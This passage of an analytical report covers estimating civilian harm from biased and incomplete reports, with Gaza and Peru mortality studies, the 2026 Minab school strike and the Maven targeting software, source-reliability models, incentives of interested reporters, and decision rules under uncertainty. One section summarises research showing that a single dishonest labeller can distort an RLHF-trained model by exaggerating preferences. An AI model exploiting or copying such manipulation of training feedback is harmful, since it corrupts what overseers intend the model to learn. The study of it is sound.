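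The ministry produced two of the three lists, so those two may share gaps. The NZ Herald reported that Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, said the result was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested. Spagat led a separate household survey that did not depend on lists. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the intervals from plausible versions of the earlier model ran from 47,457 to 88,332.

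For the survey, interviewers visited 2,000 households in 200 sampling areas around the start of January 2025. They asked one adult in each to list everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, and then what had happened to each person. Scaled up to the whole population, the answers implied 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025. The two studies give similar figures for the ministry's reporting rate:

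| Study | Ministry's count | Estimated deaths (95% interval) | Implied reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lists, to June 2024 | 37,877 | 64,260 (55,298–78,525) | 59% (48–68%) |
| Household survey, to January 2025 | 49,090 | 75,200 (63,600–86,800) | 65% (57–77%) |

This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two linked lists would be, because surveys and death records tend to have different errors. The survey could not include households in which everyone had died. Interviewers could not enter the north or Rafah, so from those areas they could interview only people who had fled. Spagat and colleagues calculated that higher death rates among those who stayed could raise the estimate by 7 to 27 per cent. They also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

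Others think the survey's estimate may be too high. *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (Eyal, 2026) reports on a letter to the journal from the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the researcher Mark Zlochin. They argue that location data show that interviewers kept mainly to homes on main roads and sometimes worked outside their assigned areas. They also say that divided families may have reported the same death twice, and that one team recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths though it visited only a small fraction of the households.

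The survey paper had already examined that team, which recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. The team had worked in some heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Without its interviews, the estimate falls to 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100. The ministry's count is still below that range. To prevent double counting, interviewers had asked only about people who lived in the same household before the war. Households in the sample were also smaller on average than those in the population, which is some evidence that people did not add relatives from elsewhere. But leaving out one team does not resolve the complaint about main roads, because that complaint applies to other teams too.

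Both studies contradict the claim that the ministry inflated its total. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also cites three studies that found no evidence of systematic over-reporting. The make-up of the ministry's list seems plausible too, since women, children and older people account for 54.0 per cent of its deaths and 56.2 per cent of those in the survey. But a list that is too short overall can still contain some false entries, and none of these figures shows how many of the men were fighters.

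When a reporting rate isn't known exactly, Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues give it a probability distribution, which can include values above 100 per cent in case the count is too high. They divide the reported deaths by many values drawn from this distribution and carry the whole spread of results into their estimates of life expectancy.

Dividing a tally by each possible reporting rate and averaging the results can give a different answer from dividing by the middle rate. Suppose a tally records 45,000 deaths and its reporting rate is equally likely to be 50 or 70 per cent. The true toll is then either 90,000 or about 64,300, and the average of the two is about 77,100. Dividing by the middle rate of 60 per cent would give 75,000 and would not show the range.

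### The dispute over Peru

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used capture–recapture in 2003 to estimate deaths in the country's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. Its six sources named 21,951 people who had died, but it estimated that 69,280 had died in total. It attributed 46 per cent of the deaths to the Shining Path guerrillas, 30 per cent to the state and the rest to others.

The estimate for Shining Path was the weak point. Of the 9,336 people the group was known to have killed, 9,034 were on the commission's own list, and the other lists mostly recorded killings by the state. The lists overlapped too little to estimate Shining Path's killings directly, so the commission estimated the killings by both sides together and subtracted an estimate for the state. The economist Silvio Rendón challenged this indirect method in 2019 and estimated about 48,000 deaths, more of them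 caused by the state than by Shining Path.

In 2006 the government published a new dataset with 20,468 usable records, including 12,442 killings by Shining Path. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, added it to the six earlier sources, which raised the number of named victims to 34,962. About 13,000 of them were on none of the earlier lists, so the commission was right that its sources had missed a great many deaths.

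These figures also allow a rough check with the two-list formula. About 7,460 people were on both the new list and the earlier ones, so the estimate is 21,951 × 20,468 / 7,460, or about 60,000. The same calculation for Shining Path alone gives about 28,000 killings, not far below the commission's 31,331. The check assumes that the new list was independent of the earlier ones. If families who testified to the commission were also more likely to register with the government, both results are too low.

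Manrique-Vallier and colleagues used a more flexible model. It sorts victims into hidden groups, each with its own chances of appearing on each list, and assumes that the lists are independent within a group. Their cautious estimate was 58,234 deaths and their more liberal one was 65,958. They also found that Shining Path had killed more people than the state. Patrick Ball, one of the three researchers, had worked on the commission's estimate, so the check was not entirely independent.

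The 95 per cent intervals were 56,741 to 61,289 for the cautious estimate and 61,462 to 75,387 for the liberal one. The intervals do not overlap, even though the same researchers produced both from the same lists. Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after a model has been chosen, so an organisation that relies on only one interval will be too confident.

### Learning which sources to trust

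Sources also disagree about whether harm occurred in an incident. A majority vote treats every source as equally reliable. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each source's reliability from how it agrees with the others, even when none of the true answers are known. Their example used doctors who had assessed the same patients differently.

The method gives each source two unknown rates: how often it reports harm when harm occurred, and how often it reports harm when none did. It then works as follows:

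1. Start with a rough probability of harm for each incident, such as the share of sources that reported it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate each source's two rates.
3. Use the rates to recalculate the probability for each incident, giving reliable sources more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

Suppose harm occurred in 30 per cent of incidents, and the method has arrived at these rates for three sources:

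| Source | Reports harm when it occurred | Reports harm when it did not | Report on this incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 10% | Harm |
| Y | 60% | 5% | No harm |
| Z | 70% | 30% | Harm |

If harm occurred, the chance of these three reports is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224. If it did not, the chance is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.0285. The probability of harm is therefore:

(0.3 × 0.224) / (0.3 × 0.224 + 0.7 × 0.0285) ≈ 0.77

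It may seem strange that agreement alone can reveal accuracy. A simpler case shows why it can. Suppose each source is equally accurate about harmful and harmless incidents, and is right more often than not. Let *c* be twice the rate at which two sources agree, minus one, and let *a* be twice a source's accuracy, minus one. If the sources make their errors independently, then:

*a*ₓ² = *c*ₓᵧ × *c*ₓ𝓏 / *c*ᵧ𝓏

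If X and Y agree on 74 per cent of incidents, X and Z on 66 per cent, and Y and Z on 62 per cent, the values of *c* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So *a*ₓ is 0.8 and X is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for Y and 70 per cent for Z.

Now suppose that Z copies Y. Those two always agree, and each agrees with X on 74 per cent of incidents. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100 per cent for Y and Z and 74 per cent for X. But Y is still right 80 per cent of the time and X 90 per cent, so the formula ranks the worse source and its copy above the better one. X would still get the lowest rating if more sources copied Y.

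Sources can make the same error without copying each other if they share a blind spot. Suppose an incident is equally likely to have been harmful or harmless, and an assessor who watches aerial video clears every harmless incident but also 20 per cent of harmful ones. After one clearance, the probability of harm is about 17 per cent. After three independent clearances, it would be under 1 per cent. But if all three assessors watched the same footage and would all miss any people inside the building for the same reason, the probability stays at about 17 per cent.

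More elaborate models allow for such links. In the capture–recapture model that Bhuyan and Chatterjee use, some people have the same status on one list as on another, and the model estimates their share along with the total. The organisation can often do better by finding out where each report came from. Five news stories based on one social media post should count as one source, and so should three assessments of one video. A random audit can then measure each source's error rates against settled cases, a check that does not depend on the sources agreeing with each other.

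### Keeping the probability

A probabilistic label records an incident's probability of harm, such as 77 per cent. Recording that incident simply as "harm" would discard the difference between 77 and 99 per cent and distort totals in the same way as the military's 51 per cent rule. When engineers train a model on the probabilistic label, the incident counts as 0.77 of a harmful example and 0.23 of a harmless one, so the model's training error on that incident is lowest when it predicts 77 per cent. The organisation also needs to check its labels. If it audits 100 incidents labelled at about 77 per cent, roughly 77 should turn out to have been harmful.

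An estimated total is the sum of the probabilities. In the running example, suppose the sources imply an average probability of harm of 37.5 per cent for A's 160 unresolved uses. That adds 60 expected harmful uses to the 40 confirmed ones, for an estimated total of 100. If the probabilities are correct and the cases are unrelated, the true total should be within about 12 of that estimate, so A's harm rate should be between 8.8 and 11.2 per cent.

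That range is too narrow if one judgement affects every case. Suppose all 160 probabilities depend on how far the organisation trusts a single monitoring group, and their average could reasonably be from 20 to 55 per cent. A's rate could then be between 7.2 and 12.8 per cent. B's rate cannot exceed 6.8 per cent, so the organisation can still conclude that A is more harmful. If the average could be as low as 15 per cent, A's rate could be 6.4 per cent, and the organisation could no longer be certain that A is more harmful.

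## Weighing reports from parties with a stake in the answer

An interested party may change its reports once it learns how an organisation uses them. The organisation can still learn from those reports if it knows what the party wants and how hard the party looked for harm.

### Who reports, and what they stand to gain

After an air strike, nearly everyone who knows anything about the harm has some interest in how others describe it.

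| Party | What it can know | Reason to understate harm | Reason to overstate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit that acted | Its orders, flight records and video | Discipline, reputation | Almost none |
| Its government | The unit's records, plus other intelligence | Political cost, legal claims | To discredit a previous government |
| The opposing side | The site, the hospitals and the dead, if it holds the area | To hide its own fighters or weapons | Propaganda, diplomatic pressure |
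| Claimants | Who was in the building | Fear of retribution | Compensation, recognition |
| Monitoring groups | Public and local sources | Fear of publishing a claim that proves false | Attention, funding |
| The software's supplier | How the product works, and perhaps its logs | Sales, liability | To sell a safety feature |

The supplier's position is the least familiar. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection at Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System. Such a supplier loses business if people blame its software for a death, but may gain business if they blame old data that its software could have checked. A supplier may also not know how its software was used. According to Amnesty International USA, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used its software to select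 targets in Iran.

### Lying, not looking and demanding more proof

If an investigator admits only 30 of every 100 true cases, readers can't tell from the tally alone whether the investigator is lying about the other 70, never examined them, or examined them and found evidence that fell short of a high standard.

Much of the evidence from Iraq and Syria fits the two more innocent explanations, neither of which requires anyone to have lied. The coalition closed some files early, and assessors often demanded more proof than the rules required.

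A failure to look for harm can still be deliberate, and the decision can come from officials far above the assessors. ProPublica reports that in 2025 Trump administration officials sidelined the Pentagon's plan for avoiding civilian deaths. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) adds that staff cuts at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office, stopped its work updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. With fewer staff, an office will find less harm, even if the people who remain are honest.

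### How much a denial is worth

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an incident caused harm. An investigator admits a share *s* of true cases and never admits harm that did not happen. After a denial, the chance of harm is:

P(harm | denial) = 0.1 × (1 − *s*) / (0.1 × (1 − *s*) + 0.9)

| Share of true cases the investigator admits | Chance of harm after a denial |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
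| 60% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The first row is close to the detection rate of aerial video in the Afghan cases, so a denial based on such footage should hardly change anyone's mind. The chance of harm after a denial also depends on how likely harm seemed before it. If witnesses and photographs have already raised that chance to 90 per cent, a denial from the 30 per cent investigator lowers it only to 86 per cent, and one from the 95 per cent investigator still leaves it at 31 per cent.

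Knowing why an investigator misses cases can make the denials more useful. Suppose the 30 per cent investigator is honest and never makes a mistake, but examines only 30 per cent of incidents. If every denial reads "no harm found", each one leaves a 7.2 per cent chance of harm. If the organisation also asks the investigator to record which incidents they examined, the chance is zero for denials that followed an examination and 10 per cent for the rest. If the investigator misses cases by demanding too much proof, the organisation can ask for a probability instead of a verdict. Neither request helps if the investigator lies, so somebody else has to check a liar's cases.

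An admission against interest usually deserves more weight than a denial. The weight depends on how much more often the reporter makes the statement when it is true than when it is false. Suppose the chance that an incident caused harm is 10 per cent before anyone reports on it, and the operator admits harm in 30 per cent of harmful incidents and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. An admission is then 300 times as likely if harm occurred, and it raises the chance of harm to 97 per cent. If a claimant alleges harm in 90 per cent of harmful incidents and 20 per cent of harmless ones, an allegation raises the chance only to 33 per cent. But if that claimant says that nobody was hurt, the chance falls to 1.4 per cent, compared with 7 per cent after a denial by the operator.

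Some admissions only appear to be against the speaker's interest. A government may admit a small harm to end questions about a larger one, and an anonymous official who blames the armed forces may be trying to damage a rival. Even a sincere admission is evidence only for what it admits. An operator who accepts responsibility for a strike may still understate the number of dead.

### What each side knew and said about Minab

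On 28 February 2026 a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, though a fence had separated the two for years.

The US military soon knew more than it said. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site, and knew that its own forces had attacked targets nearby. It needed longer to verify Iran's claim about the school. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen reported for CNN that the first two stages of the damage assessment pointed to US responsibility within a week.

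The press learned of this quickly. On 5 March, Reuters (2026) reported that US military investigators believed American forces were responsible. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) described a preliminary internal finding with the same conclusion. Its journalists had also verified a video released by an Iranian news agency, which showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door. The same day, the Washington Post (2026) reported that the school building had been on a US target list. One of its sources said the military had identified the building as a factory. Another did not know whether the military had hit the school by mistake or taken it for an arms depot.

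In public, Iran blamed the United States for the strike, and President Trump pointed to Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. The investigators submitted their report in April, but US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, kept it for review. On 19 May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

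Pamuk and Singh (2026), in *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*, report Trump's position on 24 June. Around the same time he said, "I don't think it was us", and admitted he had not read the Pentagon's report. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but suggested that images of missile fragments might be AI-generated.

On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. It had written to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev. The State Department dismissed the report, citing what it called the Human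 Rights Council's record of anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a Pentagon plan to withhold its own findings until after the November elections.

Trump's denials should have changed an outsider's estimate very little, since a person who has not read the evidence would probably say the same thing either way. The leaks deserve more weight because they came from inside the institution that stood to lose. But several newspapers may have relied on the same few officials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Tomahawk video came from an interested party, but it is useful because outsiders could check it and the United States is the only country in the war that fires Tomahawks.

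### The death toll and the cause

The death counts differed less than the accounts of who was responsible. The table draws mainly on the Associated Press. Shalev gives the prosecutor's figure, and Reuters gives the figure Tehran was using in late March.

| Who counted | Deaths at the school |
|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, 28 February | At least 108, which they thought too low |
| Iranian state media, next day | About 150 |
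| Iranian state media, soon afterwards | 168 |
| Iranian government, late March | More than 175 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 |
| Airwars | 157–168, including 157 people it could identify |
| UN mission | At least 156 |

The UN figure of at least 156 is the mission's total for two strikes, at least 178, minus the 22 deaths it counted at the other site. CNN quoted Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults died, 182 in total. The 168 may be the usual total for all deaths, misreported as the number of children, since Airwars identified 123 children and 34 adults.

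Iran had strong reasons to exaggerate the death toll at Minab, and its team in the peace talks named itself "Minab 168". Its claims were also harder to check because it shut down the internet and people were afraid to speak to foreign journalists. Yet 168 is within Airwars' range, and an Iranian prosecutor gave a figure slightly below the number of people Airwars identified. These counts may not be fully independent, because Iran controlled much of the information that left Minab. Even so, a system that rejected all Iranian reports would have made a larger error than one that accepted them and overstated the toll by a tenth.

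The cause is harder to establish. An official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who prepared targets did not know this. CNN's sources said commanders bypassed warnings about old data to save time. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises interviews by the news site Semafor in which former military officials and others blamed people rather than software. Blaming people goes against the commanders' interests, but it suits anyone who wants the military to keep buying AI. Outsiders cannot check what the software contributed because the investigation is still secret.

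The military also left some evidence unexamined. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant intelligence. An official told Cohen that the independent investigation had replaced it. Other sources said that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage review contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the agency's director lost his job. The sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

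Even so, the military appears to have changed its practice. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes dozens of updates to the Maven Smart System since the strike. Palantir made them with Central Command and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. Staff also tightened the review of planned targets. But the software cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so outdated entries can remain there.

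The military made these changes without officially accepting responsibility. A model trained on the public tally would have had no confirmed harm to learn from, even though the people running the operation had already acted on the lesson. The changes are weak evidence about the cause. The military had less reason to make them if it believed its data on the school was sound, but public pressure could also have led to them.

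The Pentagon has been quicker in the past. It accepted responsibility less than a month after a missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021. So an admission rate measured under one government, or on cases with little at stake, may be wrong for the next case.

### When silence gives the reporter away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a party's silence can reveal all the information it is withholding. Suppose an operator's true harm rate is equally likely to be 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent. The operator knows the rate and can publish proof of it or stay silent.

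1. If silence meant nothing, outsiders would assume the average, 10 per cent. Operators with rates of 0 and 5 per cent would therefore publish.
2. Outsiders would then expect a silent operator to have a rate of 10, 15 or 20 per cent, which averages 15. The operator at 10 per cent would now publish too.
3. Silence would now suggest 17.5 per cent, so the operator at 15 per cent would publish.
4. Only the operator at 20 per cent would have nothing to gain, so outsiders could read silence as 20 per cent.

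The argument holds only if the operator knows the rate, publishing proof costs nothing, nobody can fake the proof, and outsiders know which way the operator would like to mislead them. Outsiders must also assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

Ronald Dye (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) examined what happens when the reporter may have no evidence. Suppose half of operators have never measured their harm rate and cannot prove that they haven't. Operators who know their rate is 0, 5 or 10 per cent still publish it. Those at 15 and 20 per cent can stay silent and be mistaken for operators that never measured. The average rate of all silent operators is about 12 per cent, so the worst operator looks much better than it is.

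Measuring harm can only help an operator that can keep the result secret, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. An operator has a reason not to measure when a bad result might leak, or when knowing about harm would create a duty to act on it. CNN's sources described the first motive, fear of a leak, after Minab.

Ignorance about Minab was plausible in the first days of March, but much less so after April, when the military had a report. Silence after that date should count against the silent party, but less heavily than in the theory, because releasing a military report can expose secrets unrelated to fault.

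### When nobody can check the statement

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the opposite case, which economists call cheap talk. The reporter knows the truth and can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot verify the report. The two want similar but not identical decisions, and the listener knows how far their interests differ.

Suppose the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, with every value equally likely, and the operator wants the organisation to believe a figure 2 percentage points below the truth. The organisation cannot trust a precise figure, because the operator would always understate it. But the operator can credibly say whether the rate is above or below 14 per cent. The organisation would then estimate the midpoint of the reported range, which is 17 per cent or 7 per cent. An operator whose rate is exactly 14 per cent would like the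 organisation to believe 12, which is equally far from 7 and 17. An operator with a higher rate prefers the estimate of 17 and one with a lower rate prefers 7, so neither has a reason to lie.

No finer set of statements works in this example. If the operator wanted to shade the rate by 5 points or more, its statements would carry no information. These results apply to a single reporter who speaks once and whose loss grows with the square of the distance between the listener's estimate and the one the reporter wants. A reporter who expects to need the listener's trust later may be more truthful. But it may also earn that trust by reporting minor incidents truthfully, then use it to mislead the listener about a serious one, so an organisation should be wary of applying a reliability score from small cases to a large one.

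### Paying reporters to agree

An organisation that cannot check reports could pay two reporters when they agree. Suppose harm occurs in 10 per cent of incidents, and each reporter independently judges an incident correctly 80 per cent of the time. When one reporter sees signs of harm, there is still a 62 per cent chance that the other will report none. The first reporter is therefore more likely to be paid for hiding the signs of harm than for reporting them.

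In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better payment method called peer prediction. The organisation turns each report into a forecast of what the other reporter will say, then pays according to the forecast's accuracy. In this example, a report of harm becomes a forecast that there is a 38 per cent chance the other reporter will report harm, and a report of no harm lowers that chance to 22 per cent. A reporter earns the most on average by being honest, if the other reporter is honest too.

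The weakness is collusion. Under one common scoring rule, two honest reporters would each earn an average of 0.81 out of 1, while two who always reported no harm would earn 0.95. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh addressed this in 2013 by comparing reports across several incidents. In a simple version, the organisation pays for the rate at which the reporters agree about the same incident, minus the rate at which their reports match across different incidents. For each dollar at stake:

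| What the two reporters do | Average payment to each |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | 6.5 cents |
| Always give the same answer | 0 |
| One reports honestly and the other copies | 38.5 cents |

Reporters must not be able to see each other's answers, because copying pays about six times as much as honest work. Monitoring groups that draw on the same social media posts would earn the higher payment without meaning to collude. The payment also has to exceed whatever the reporter gains by misleading the organisation. A few cents might be enough for hired reviewers with little at stake, but it will not persuade a government to accept blame for bombing a school.

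### When a system learns from the tally

Training a system on a tally gives reporters a new reason to distort it, because each report can now change what the system does. In the running example, the organisation has confirmed 40 harmful uses of procedure A and 48 of procedure B. A manager who prefers B could reverse that order by keeping nine of B's cases unconfirmed, and an outsider could do the same by getting nine false reports against A confirmed. Any reporting rate the organisation measured before it began training on the tally may no longer hold.

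Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied this problem for AI models that learn from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Each person, or labeller, wants the finished model to follow their own preferences. A learning method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting those preferences. The researchers proved that two existing methods are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest labeller could, in the worst case, eliminate almost all of the group's benefit. The labeller does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody else cares about, which gives them influence over everything else.

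With *k* labellers, any strategyproof method, meaning one that no labeller can manipulate, can achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof builds on a voting theorem, by which a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can serve the rest of the group very badly.

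Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves labellers only a small incentive to lie. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how much weight each labeller gives to each feature of an output, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, and repeat this for every combination of plausible values.
3. Choose the policy whose benefit is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

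The median helps because one extreme report usually moves it less than it moves the mean. If five estimates of a harm rate are 4, 9, 10, 11 and 12 per cent, the mean is 9.2 and the median is 10. If the lowest reporter changes its figure to zero, the mean falls to 8.4. If the highest instead changes its figure to 40, the mean rises to 14.8. The median stays at 10 in both cases.

The limit on how much a labeller can gain by lying halves each time the number of comparisons per labeller quadruples. This works only if the comparisons cover the whole range of policies, including bad ones. The guarantee on the quality of the chosen policy also needs many labellers, and if their number doubles, each must supply about four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the error from growing. The researchers also have to assume that the system can adjust every feature independently of the others.

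Unlike a labeller's honest preference, which counts as correct by definition, a harm report makes a factual claim that can be wrong. If three of five reporters work for the operator, the median will be a figure the operator's side would accept. Many incidents have only two or three reporters, and the median of two reports is just their mean.

### Making concealment a bad bet

A random audit can change what people report as well as reveal what they left out. Concealing harm does not pay on average if:

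chance of an audit × penalty if caught > gain from concealment

Suppose admitting a harmful use costs the team that runs procedure A $50,000, so hiding one saves it that amount, and the penalty for being caught is $400,000 in all. To deter concealment, the chance of an audit has to be above 12.5 per cent. Auditing 16 of A's 160 unresolved cases gives a chance of only 10 per cent and an expected penalty of $40,000. That sample can show that A is more harmful than B, but it is too small to deter concealment. Auditing 24 cases would raise the expected penalty to $60,000.

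Auditors also miss some hidden harm. If they found only 60 per cent of it, the organisation would have to audit 34 of the 160 cases. If the penalty applies only to people who knew about the harm, the team can escape it by not looking, so a failure to look has to carry a penalty too.

The condition assumes that the team cannot guess which cases the auditors will draw, and that someone can punish the team. An organisation can punish its own staff, and a legal duty to report may make a company punishable too. States mostly lack this power over one another. The UN mission's report on Minab is not legally binding, and a government that expects no penalty from such an inquiry can conceal harm however likely the inquiry is.

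Reducing the amount a team loses by admitting a harmful use has the same effect as raising the penalty. If an admission cost the team $30,000 instead of $50,000, the original audit of 16 cases would be enough, provided the auditors found most of what the team had hidden.

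## Deciding how far to change behaviour on uncertain evidence

An organisation usually has to act before it knows how much harm its procedures cause. If nobody has audited the unresolved cases in the running example, the records are consistent with a harm rate of 4 to 20 per cent for procedure A and 4.8 to 6.8 per cent for B. The organisation must still choose a procedure now and decide how much extra caution to apply.

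### Choosing from a range

Each range is as wide as the share of unresolved cases, which is 16 percentage points for A and 2 for B. According to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), no valid range can be narrower without more information or assumptions. The ranges overlap but can still support a choice. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out three rules for a decision-maker in this position.

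A decision-maker who can assign a probability to each possibility can choose the option with the lowest expected harm. If unresolved cases are equally likely to be harmful under both procedures, procedure A has the lower expected harm only when that likelihood is below about 6 per cent.

Without credible probabilities, the decision-maker can choose the option with the better worst case, a rule called maximin. B's worst case is 6.8 per cent and A's is 20, so this rule favours B. Another rule, minimax regret, is to compare how much worse each option could turn out than the other. A could be up to 15.2 points worse than B, if A's rate were 20 per cent and B's 4.8. B could be up to 2.8 points worse than A, if B's rate were 6.8 per cent and A's 4, so this rule also favours B.

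Manski shows that dividing the uses between A and B can reduce the largest possible regret further. Here the best division gives 84 per cent of uses to B and 16 per cent to A, which lowers the maximum regret from 2.8 points to about 2.4. That is a small gain for continuing to use a procedure that may harm people one time in five. The extra uses of A also will not narrow its range unless someone audits them.

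An added assumption can narrow the range, at the price of being wrong if the assumption is. Suppose the organisation used A 500 times in a district that journalists can reach and 500 times in one they cannot:

| District | Confirmed | Unresolved | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 38 | 22 | 7.6–12% |
| Closed | 2 | 138 | 0.4–28% |

If A is equally harmful in both districts, its rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 7.6 and 12 per cent, which is higher than any possible rate for B. But the open district may be a crowded city and the closed one farmland. In that case the assumption fails, and we have to go back to the wider range.

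### Assuming the best and assuming the worst

A system that updates automatically needs a value for each unresolved case. An optimistic learner assumes the good outcome and a pessimistic learner assumes the bad one, so each uses one end of the range of possible values.

Han's method is optimistic. It counts every missing result as harmless, adds a margin for chance, and never lets an option's score recover once it has fallen. It then picks the least-used option among those with scores close to the best. Optimism gives low regret in theory because it tends to correct itself. If the system overrates a harmful option, it keeps using it until reports of harm bring the score down.

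The correction works only if enough of the harm is discovered. In the running example, too much of A's harm stays hidden, so the system would keep using A.

A more basic objection applies even when every harm is reported immediately. If procedure A truly harms people in 10 per cent of uses and procedure B in 6 per cent, a learner needs about 370 uses of each before the expected difference is two standard errors. In its 370 uses, A harms people about 37 times, some 15 more than B would have. In a regret calculation, those 15 count as a fixed loss, trivial beside the benefit of the thousands of better choices that follow.

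Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that this reasoning assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes. A self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. They prove that, if losses have no limit and situations can be arbitrarily unfamiliar, a learner that always acts on its first turn can have infinite expected regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most methods with formal guarantees depend on trying every possible behaviour.

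Choosing B because it seems less harmful is different from choosing A to find out how harmful it is, even if B harms people too and every use of either procedure is a kind of trial. A company can reasonably test two ways of routing customer requests if the worst result is a delayed reply. But the information gained from trying A again does not justify the test when it may kill someone who never agreed to it.

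Pessimistic learners avoid this. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to score each policy by the worst estimate that is plausible given the data, then pick the policy with the best score. In the running example, this gives B.

Pessimism counts against procedures used where nobody can investigate. Suppose the organisation uses a third procedure, C, in a district that investigators can rarely enter. After 1,000 uses it has 10 confirmed harms and 90 unresolved cases, so C's rate is between 1 and 10 per cent. A pessimistic learner would replace C with B, because C's highest possible rate is 10 per cent and B's is 6.8. If C's true rate is 3 per cent, the replacement doubles the harm to people in the district. A learner using minimax regret would narrowly keep C, since the maximum regret is 5.2 percentage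 points for keeping C and 5.8 for switching to B.

A pessimistic rule also gives staff a reason to clear cases carelessly. If A's team cleared 133 of its 160 unresolved cases without investigating them, A's worst case would fall to 6.7 per cent, just below B's. Under an optimistic rule, the team would instead have a reason to leave harmful cases unresolved. Either rule therefore needs audits of closed cases.

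### When caution stops the learning

A pessimistic learner that wrongly drops an option may never discover its mistake. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calls this the hot stove effect and shows that it occurs even if the learner only tries the option less often. In one example, an option's results average zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first results were good on average but only once more if they were bad. About 59 per cent of such learners end up with an average below zero, because those with bad first results collect less new evidence to offset them.

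Liaw and Plaut prove that no method, however cautious, can guarantee good results if every situation is very unlike anything the learner knows. Trying the action risks catastrophe, and abstaining teaches the learner nothing about what the action would have done. Under their method, the learner acts only in situations fairly close to familiar ones, and stops where the evidence already shows harm. An organisation could likewise reserve C for cases that resemble those with known results.

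Another option is to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that when mistakes can be irreparable, a learner that doesn't keep consulting a mentor is, in general, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the share of decisions that need a consultation can fall towards zero.

For harm reports, an audit of past cases serves much the same purpose. A's 160 unresolved uses have already happened, so investigating them provides more evidence about A without exposing anyone to it again. An organisation that suspends a procedure should keep funding those investigations, because without new evidence the suspension will continue even if it was a mistake.

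### How likely must harm be?

Choosing between procedures is only part of the decision. The organisation can also restrict a procedure, for instance by requiring a second person to check each use. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such precautions, which *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies to icy roads. Take the precaution if:

probability of harm ≥ cost of the precaution / cost of the harm it prevents

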